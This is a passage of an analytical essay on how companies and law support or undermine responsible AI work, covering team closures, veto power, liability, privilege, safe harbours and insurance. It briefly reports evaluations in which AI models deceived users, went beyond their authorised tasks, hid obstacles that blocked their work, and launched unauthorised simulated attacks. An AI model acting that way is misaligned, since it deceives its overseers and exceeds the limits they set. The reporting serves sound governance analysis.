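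More than 120 of the studies report that companies still give responsible AI work a lower priority than building and releasing AI, and more than 120 report that the people doing it still lack expertise or training. In one study, practitioners tried to prevent sex discrimination by deleting sex from the data, although a model can often infer it from other details. In another, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. More than 100 studies also found the available guidance too abstract or too general for the specific product. Start-ups have the least time and money for responsible AI work.

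These findings come mostly from asking people. Of the studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks them about it, and only two reported controlled experiments.

Interviews are a good way to learn how a warning gets lost, because only the people in the meeting know, but they don't reliably show how often this happens. The figure of 120 is the number of studies, not companies, and many researchers may have interviewed staff at the same few firms. These studies also tend to recruit people who care about responsible AI, and staff in most departments would probably say that theirs deserves more money. Awareness may seem to have grown partly because staff have learned what to tell an interviewer. Still, the complaint about low priority has recurred from 2019 to 2025, so it is unlikely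 to come from just a few disgruntled employees.

More importantly, interviews don't measure products, so they can't show whether a well-funded team prevents more harm than a neglected one. Few of the studies focus on generative AI, and only nine included participants from Asia. The evidence is also thin for the companies that now matter most, and Deng and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among those researchers still need to study.

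### Why warnings get lost

Two earlier interview studies describe the obstacles. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova et al., 2021) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. It reports that most organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press, and that nobody was clearly responsible for the work. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) describes responsible AI staff as "ethics entrepreneurs", who try to establish new practices without much formal power. They struggled because their companies prioritised product launches, measured success in numbers and constantly reorganised.

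The specialist with the hiring tool would face all of these obstacles. Her company judges the product manager on whether the tool ships on time. The company has a figure for sales lost through delay but none for applicants wrongly rejected, and if she prevents those rejections, there will be none to count. She has to rely on persuasion, and may hold back smaller concerns to save goodwill for this one. If the company reorganises next month, the manager she has spent a year winning over may move to another team.

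Bringing responsible AI staff in early partly substitutes for giving them authority, because a product is easier to change at the start. The developers chose attendance as their target months ago, and replacing it now would take a lot of work. Had the specialist joined at the start, following the same advice would have taken almost no extra work, and she would have needed much less power to get it accepted. Deng and colleagues report that product teams often set the timetable and budget for responsible AI work, which leaves staff time for only a superficial check.

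Some practitioners told researchers that they try to persuade managers by promising long-term profit or a better reputation, but others found that this produces superficial changes. Requests from paying customers can be more effective, and so can the law. Before anyone enforced regulation, companies hired staff and wrote policies because they expected it. The specialist might do best to tell the legal department that the tool may break disability law.

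Ethical warnings can go unheeded for reasons other than commercial pressure. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. The interviewees were committed to the cause, yet only some ethical concerns led to changes in the software, while others were narrowed, postponed or dropped. Do-Ngoc and Carmel attribute this largely to people's professions and institutions, which affect what they recognise as a problem. For example, software may treat certain features of an escort advertisement as signs of trafficking, although the same features appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. An investigator might accept a wrongly flagged advertisement as a false lead to rule out, while a support worker might worry about how a police visit would affect the woman. Giving a review team more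 power won't solve this if it consists only of investigators.

### Teams that companies dissolved or moved

Responsible AI teams have also proved easy to close.

| Date | Company | What happened | The company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Twitter | Cut nearly all of its machine learning ethics team in mass layoffs | Its new owner, Elon Musk, said it was losing more than $4 million a day |
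| March 2023 | Microsoft | Cut its ethics and society team, which had already shrunk from about 30 people to seven | Part of 10,000 job cuts; it said it was still investing in responsible AI and kept a separate office for it |
| November 2023 | Meta | Split up its Responsible AI team and moved most members to generative AI | To bring them closer to the development of products |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control far more capable AI, after both its leaders left | To spread the work across its research teams |
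| February 2026 | OpenAI | Disbanded its mission alignment team and reassigned the members | Routine reorganisation |

Closing a responsible AI team does not prove that a company's products will be more harmful, and Meta's reason for doing so deserves serious consideration. Staff who work alongside developers can object while a design is still easy to change. But they may report to a manager whose bonus depends on the launch. Moving staff into product teams makes most sense if someone outside those teams still decides their pay and promotion.

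Twitter's case shows that past success does little to protect a responsible AI team. Its team helped expose bias in Twitter's photo-cropping software, but the company cut the team the following year.

A team may also not receive the budget it was promised. In 2023, OpenAI announced that it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem its Superalignment team was studying. When Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned, he said that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

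### Roles, resources and pay

European regulators have tried to make such work harder to neglect. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its Commitment 8 covers who inside a company answers for systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. In *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report published in October 2026, the European Commission interprets the commitment and focuses on its four responsibilities, which it considers most in need of clarification.

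| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | The heads of research and product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work | A chief risk officer who does not run products |
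| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | Internal or external auditors |

The most useful idea here is to make the head of product responsible for the risk. In the hiring example, the specialist has to convince the product manager that there is a problem. If the manager answered to the board for harm to applicants, he would have to explain why he thought the tool was ready. The code wouldn't apply to an ordinary hiring tool, but its maker could still divide responsibility in the same way.

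Commitment 8 also requires companies to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters, as Leike's complaint suggests, because a safety team that can't run large tests has to trust other people's results. Companies must also promote a healthy risk culture, which the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* mentions alongside protection for whistleblowers.

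A company could fill all four roles on paper without changing anything. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates developers' safety policies partly on whether they provide for a risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function and a board committee. A high score would show that the company had put these provisions in writing. To learn whether they work, an assessor would have to ask when the risk officer last changed a decision, and whether the board ever heard a concern that the head of product would rather not have raised. Deng and colleagues found that internal review boards for algorithms remain fairly rare and often lack clear authority or resources.

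Pay is a more direct way to change priorities. In 2024, Microsoft announced that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on their work on cybersecurity. But a small safety bonus may not outweigh the rewards for shipping. Suppose the product manager would lose $30,000 of his bonus by delaying the hiring tool for a month. If he launches it, he thinks there is a 5% chance that the fault will be discovered while he still has the job and that he will lose $100,000. His expected loss from launching is only $5,000, so he launches. The penalty would have to exceed $600,000 to change his mind.

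The company could achieve the same result more cheaply by deducting nothing for delays the safety team has approved. Even the $5,000 would then make waiting worthwhile. The approval matters because managers might otherwise blame safety for every late project. The effect of rewards also depends on what the company measures. If it pays for completed documents, employees will produce them whether or not they change the product. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, extra effort achieved more when engineers also had good data.

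### The power to stop a release

A team that can stop a release no longer depends on persuasion, but the rules for using that power matter, particularly what happens when nobody acts. If products are released unless someone objects, an overworked specialist lets them through when she runs out of time. Requiring her written approval for each release gives the product team a reason to involve her early and provide what she needs.

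She may block too much, because people will blame her if she approves a harmful product but few will notice if she holds back a useful one. Product teams may also learn to describe their work so that it escapes review. A reasonable compromise is to let the chief executive overrule her in writing, with a copy to the board. The chief executive then has to take responsibility for releasing the product, and a later investigator can find out who made the decision.

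Under the EU's code, companies should proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but the code does not require any particular person to have a veto. There is no good experimental evidence that a veto reduces harm from AI. The case for one rests on reasoning and on practice in other safety-critical industries, which the European Commission's report also draws on.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

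On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, of whether it kept to its authorised task and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

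The decision was bad for business. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came the day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. This makes it better evidence of a working safeguard than any policy document. But Jain's public explanation does not establish that her team could have stopped the release if OpenAI's chief executive had wanted to go ahead. Testing that would require a case in which the two disagreed. The public is also more likely to hear about a cancelled model than about an objection that managers overrule, so one cancellation is weak evidence of how often safety staff get their way.

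An outsider checking the decision would need the standard OpenAI had set before the tests, the model's scores, and access to the model to repeat the tests. Jain's remark that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" provides none of these. OpenAI publishes reports of its safety tests, called system cards, for models it deploys, so the models it shelves don't get this form of scrutiny. Outsiders can at least test a model after its release. Jackson cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which had just found that GPT-6 Astra, which was already public, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

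That finding raises the question of how high OpenAI's bar was. In November the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI calls this "blocker deception" and covers it in a section of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It is close to one of the faults that Jain gave as a reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI says that extra instructions in its coding agent greatly reduce the problem. GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been much worse, but nobody outside the company can tell without comparable scores for both models.

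OpenAI has fixed some of its standards in advance. Its *Path to Astra* explains that, under the company's own framework, Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. A threshold like this gives outsiders something definite to ask about. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate checks for research, internal use and public release, and says that the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases.

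Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but shouldn't be the one to make it, because a company has strong financial reasons to release its best model and less cautious rivals may not hold back. He wants governments to assess models before release. That would help with the conflict of interest, though the agency would need staff able to judge the tests. Neither government assessment nor a team that can only stop a launch would by itself prevent harm during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

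### Anthropic's decision to delay training

Anthropic intervened earlier, before training. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had decided to require better alignment, and better protection against theft of the model, than it had at the time. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

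Anthropic's leaders seem to have made this decision themselves, so it is better evidence of their priorities than of a safety team's power. The announcement lists the areas the company wants to improve but no test it must pass before training starts, which makes it hard to tell in January whether the delay achieved its purpose. A delay that lasted until the company passed an agreed test would be easier to check and harder to cut short than one that ends in a particular month.

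People disagree about how much the delay matters. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the announcement but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both could be right, since Amodei is describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back in a race and Lifland's group is estimating how much it benefits everyone else. Anthropic's smaller-scale research also continues during the delay.

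Amodei (2026) expects careful decisions to spread because AI companies compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, responsible AI staff elsewhere gain an argument for such practices that their managers understand. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also observes that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when it goes against its own interests.

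Outsiders have a somewhat better chance of checking Anthropic's decision than OpenAI's, because METR already had staff inside Anthropic when Amodei announced the decision. Those staff could ask whether the training run had stopped, what security work was under way and who could order an early start. Anthropic could make their job easier by writing down now the conditions that must be met before training begins, and by letting METR publish whether they were met.

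## How do these approaches help or hinder one another?

If Anthropic wrote down the conditions for starting its next training run, METR and anyone who later sued the company could check its conduct against them. That could make managers more careful to meet the conditions, or reluctant to write any down.

### Evidence that reaches a court

Suppose the specialist at the hiring-tool company reports in writing that the tool rejects people who have been ill, and the product manager launches it anyway. If rejected applicants sue, her report is strong evidence that the company knew of the risk. In a negligence case, the report might also supply both figures for the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The risk of liability therefore gives the manager a reason to act on the report even if he thinks her concern is exaggerated.

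Such evidence can increase what claimants recover. In the Robodebt case, the second settlement, reached after a royal commission uncovered what officials had known, was more than four times as large as the first. Few claimants can count on a royal commission, so most depend on insiders, auditors and whatever documents a court orders the other side to produce.

Some lawmakers want to link audits directly to enforcement. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which would make the largest AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. As of July, the governor had signalled that he would sign it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) explains that the Illinois attorney general could see the auditor's report, while the public would get a summary. Under a draft federal bill, a new government centre would license auditors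 and refer problems they find to the US Attorney General.

The law can also keep the threat of liability from discouraging companies from fixing faults. American federal courts generally don't let a victim use a later repair as proof that the company had been careless. But this protection usually doesn't cover the investigation that found the fault.

### Why companies avoid writing things down

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery, but companies can withhold some of them. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, including those with an outside expert whose help the lawyer needs to give that advice. Work-product immunity covers material prepared because someone reasonably expects a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, but those are hard to establish if nobody recorded them.

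The best evidence of how this affects safety work comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, found that companies often put lawyers in charge after a break-in, largely to keep the findings confidential. The lawyers frequently told investigators not to recommend improvements, and increasingly told them not to write a final report. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) reports that some lawyers also suggested changes that hid the root cause. Lawyers also tried to prevent assessments before any break-in if these would show glaring weaknesses, according to a passage quoted in the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*.

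Making it easier for victims to get these documents may not help them much, because companies may stop producing them. After a federal court ordered one company to hand over its investigators' report, lawyers restricted written reports further, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). Courts have continued to narrow the legal privilege that lets companies withhold such reports, and Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) advises companies on how to preserve what is left, for example by having outside lawyers hire the investigators.

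These interviews show what lawyers advise but don't measure how many later break-ins that advice caused. Some interviewees worried that companies might also take fewer precautions, but they generally thought the benefits of prevention far outweighed the legal risk from the documents it produces. Fear of lawsuits probably does more damage to the record of what went wrong than to security itself.

With AI, the risk is greatest for products already in use. Suppose the hiring tool has been running for a year, and a test has a 20% chance of revealing a serious fault. Fixing the fault would save the company $2 million in future claims, after the cost of the repair. But the written result would also help past applicants win $3 million they could not otherwise prove they were owed. On average the test would cost the company $200,000, so the company has a financial reason not to run it. Before launch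 there are no past applicants, so the same test would be worth $400,000 to the company on average.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the material produced while responding to an incident, whether or not a lawyer was involved, and in return requiring companies to disclose specific technical evidence and analysis. An AI version might protect engineers' frank discussion of a failure but require the company to hand over test results and logs. That would be better than the present arrangement, which rewards companies for involving lawyers in ways that keep others from learning what the engineers know. The present arrangement could also limit what outside assessors report. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets the company redact legal advice, so METR might be able to publish less about an investigation that lawyers had run.

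### Safe harbours

A safe harbour reduces or removes liability for a company that follows a recognised standard or finds a violation itself. It is meant to make testing and documentation less risky. California's SB 813 began as a very strong safe harbour and became a weak one, as shown by analyses from the California Senate's Judiciary Committee (*SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025) and Appropriations Committee (*SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025), and by the final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

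| Version of SB 813 | What approval by a private verifier would do in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeat claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Make the court presume that the developer took reasonable care, unless the victim showed otherwise |
| Signed September 2026 | Count as relevant evidence, without deciding the case |

The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the verifiers. The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's plaintiffs' lawyers, who seldom agree, both opposed the first version. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned in its analysis that immunity removes a reason to take care and leaves injured people to bear losses that are not their fault.

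The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, and the state has until 2028 to set the criteria for verifiers. Companies don't have to use a verifier. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. These rules are weaker than those in the Gujarat trial, where factories neither chose nor paid their auditors. But thorough investigations are expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, also from McNerney's office, notes that METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. If company support were banned, public money would have to replace it.

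Texas has had a safe harbour in force since January 2026. According to DLA Piper (2025), the state cannot hold a company liable for a violation that the company discovers through its own testing, including attempts to make its system misbehave. DLA Piper treats following NIST's guidance as a defence by itself, while Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats it as a condition for using the self-discovery defence. The law refers to the most recent version of NIST's document, so a federal edit could change what a Texan company has to do to qualify.

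The Texas defences apply only when the attorney general sues, so they don't stop an injured person from suing under ordinary negligence law. Companies get 60 days to cure a violation, and have to document the cure and change their policies to prevent further violations. Penalties reach $200,000 for a violation that can't be cured, according to the National Law Review.

Colorado, by contrast, has replaced its 2024 AI Act, which would have required reasonable care to prevent discrimination and given companies defences if they met certain conditions. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, before the old law took effect. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists what was removed, including the duty of care, annual impact assessments and the defences. Without the duty, companies have much less need for the defences. Byte Back (2026) reports that companies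 instead get 60 days to cure a violation. They must still keep records and tell people about automated decisions, and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation. The law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

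Supporters of safe harbours can point to the malpractice research, in which care improved in poorly performing states after the law set a clearer and higher standard. A company that knows what the law expects can also budget for it. Whether a safe harbour makes people safer depends on what a company has to do to qualify for it.

The earlier company has a 5% chance of causing a $100 million harm, which a $2 million safeguard would cut to 2%. Suppose a $500,000 certificate gives full immunity. If the certifier reads only documents, the company buys the certificate and skips the safeguard, and the expected harm stays at $5 million. If the certifier requires the safeguard, the company spends $2.5 million in total, less than the $4 million it would expect to pay for the safeguard and the remaining harm without a certificate. The expected harm falls to $2 million, but the victims bear all of it.

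A safe harbour that removed only fines and punitive damages would avoid that last problem. Victims could still claim compensation, and companies would have less to fear from looking for faults.

### How policies became evidence of fairness

American employment law shows what can happen when courts accept documents as evidence of compliance. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal opportunity offices, ran training and set up grievance procedures. These measures became normal, although many did little to reduce discrimination. Lawyers then told employers that the measures would protect them, and presented them to judges as signs of fair treatment. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the organisations that a law regulates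 help decide what counts as obeying it.

*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It measured judicial deference, in which a judge treats a policy or procedure as evidence of fairness without examining whether it works, or despite strong evidence that it doesn't. In the trial courts, deference rose from 20–30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s to more than 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, it rose from none before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

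Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, found that employees won at least part of their case in 43% of the opinions. Each policy or procedure that a judge deferred to cut an employee's odds of doing so by about two thirds. Deferring to a policy without examining it helped the employer nearly as much as examining it and finding it adequate. On those estimates, an employee with a 43% chance would drop to about 20% in the first case and 19% in the second.

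In a 2000 case, a woman said her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's policy told her to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged her criticisms but ruled for the employer, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

Judges may sometimes decide for the employer first and mention the policy afterwards, and written opinions can't rule this out. But Krieger and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that this fully explains the link between mentioning a policy and ruling for the employer. The link held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was stronger for liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held in rulings on whether to end a case before trial, where judges must not draw inferences in the employer's favour. The sample ends in 1999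 and leaves out disputes that never reached a written opinion.

### Would courts defer to AI audits?

AI law has many of the features that led to deference in employment cases. Legal tests such as "reasonable care" are vague, and outsiders rarely see how a company makes its decisions. Companies can already show a judge things such as published principles, an ethics board and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. California's new law makes an audit relevant but doesn't specify what judges should ask about it, so a busy judge could easily give a weak audit too much credit.

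Judges can avoid this by asking whether the auditor tested the version that caused the harm, whether the tests covered that kind of fault, and what the company changed afterwards. Courts have sometimes made similar checks in employment cases. In 1986 a power company told a court that it had refused to promote a woman because of its policy against employing relatives. The court found that the company had often ignored the policy when the applicant was a man, and ruled in her favour. Krieger and colleagues advise judges to let employees gather evidence of how well a policy works, and warn government agencies against recommending policies without measuring their effect.

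Courts can examine a hiring decision more easily when an AI tool made it, because an expert can run the tool again on test CVs, whereas nobody can rerun a manager's decision from three years ago. This works only if the company has kept the version of the tool that assessed the applicant. A duty to preserve that version would therefore help a rejected applicant more than a duty to publish another policy.

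### Insurance

An insurer could give companies a financial reason to be audited by charging careful ones less, provided it can tell which ones are careful. Cyber insurance suggests this is difficult. At least four million American firms had it by 2020, twice as many as in 2016, yet researchers cited by Woods and colleagues argue that it has had little effect on prevention.

Insurers' arrangements may be part of the reason. After a break-in, the customer calls a hotline, typically run by a law firm, and a lawyer often directs the investigation. Lawyers usually advise against giving the insurer written findings, partly because sharing a privileged report can end its protection. Insurers therefore pay for advice that keeps them from learning which precautions work. They do seem to make help after a break-in cheaper and easier to get. Investigators commonly charge them about 30% less than the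 market rate.

In 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected, through a start-up called Armilla that assesses the model first. But that November the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI.

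An insurance exclusion gives a rich company more reason to be careful, because the company will have to pay claims itself, but it may leave the victims of a small company with nothing. An insurer that tests a model before covering it is in some ways better placed than an ordinary auditor, since it loses money if it misses a fault, but it has little reason to look for harms that never lead to a claim. Lawmakers could at least let companies share test results and incident reports with their insurers without losing legal privilege, so that premiums are more likely to reflect the care a company takes.
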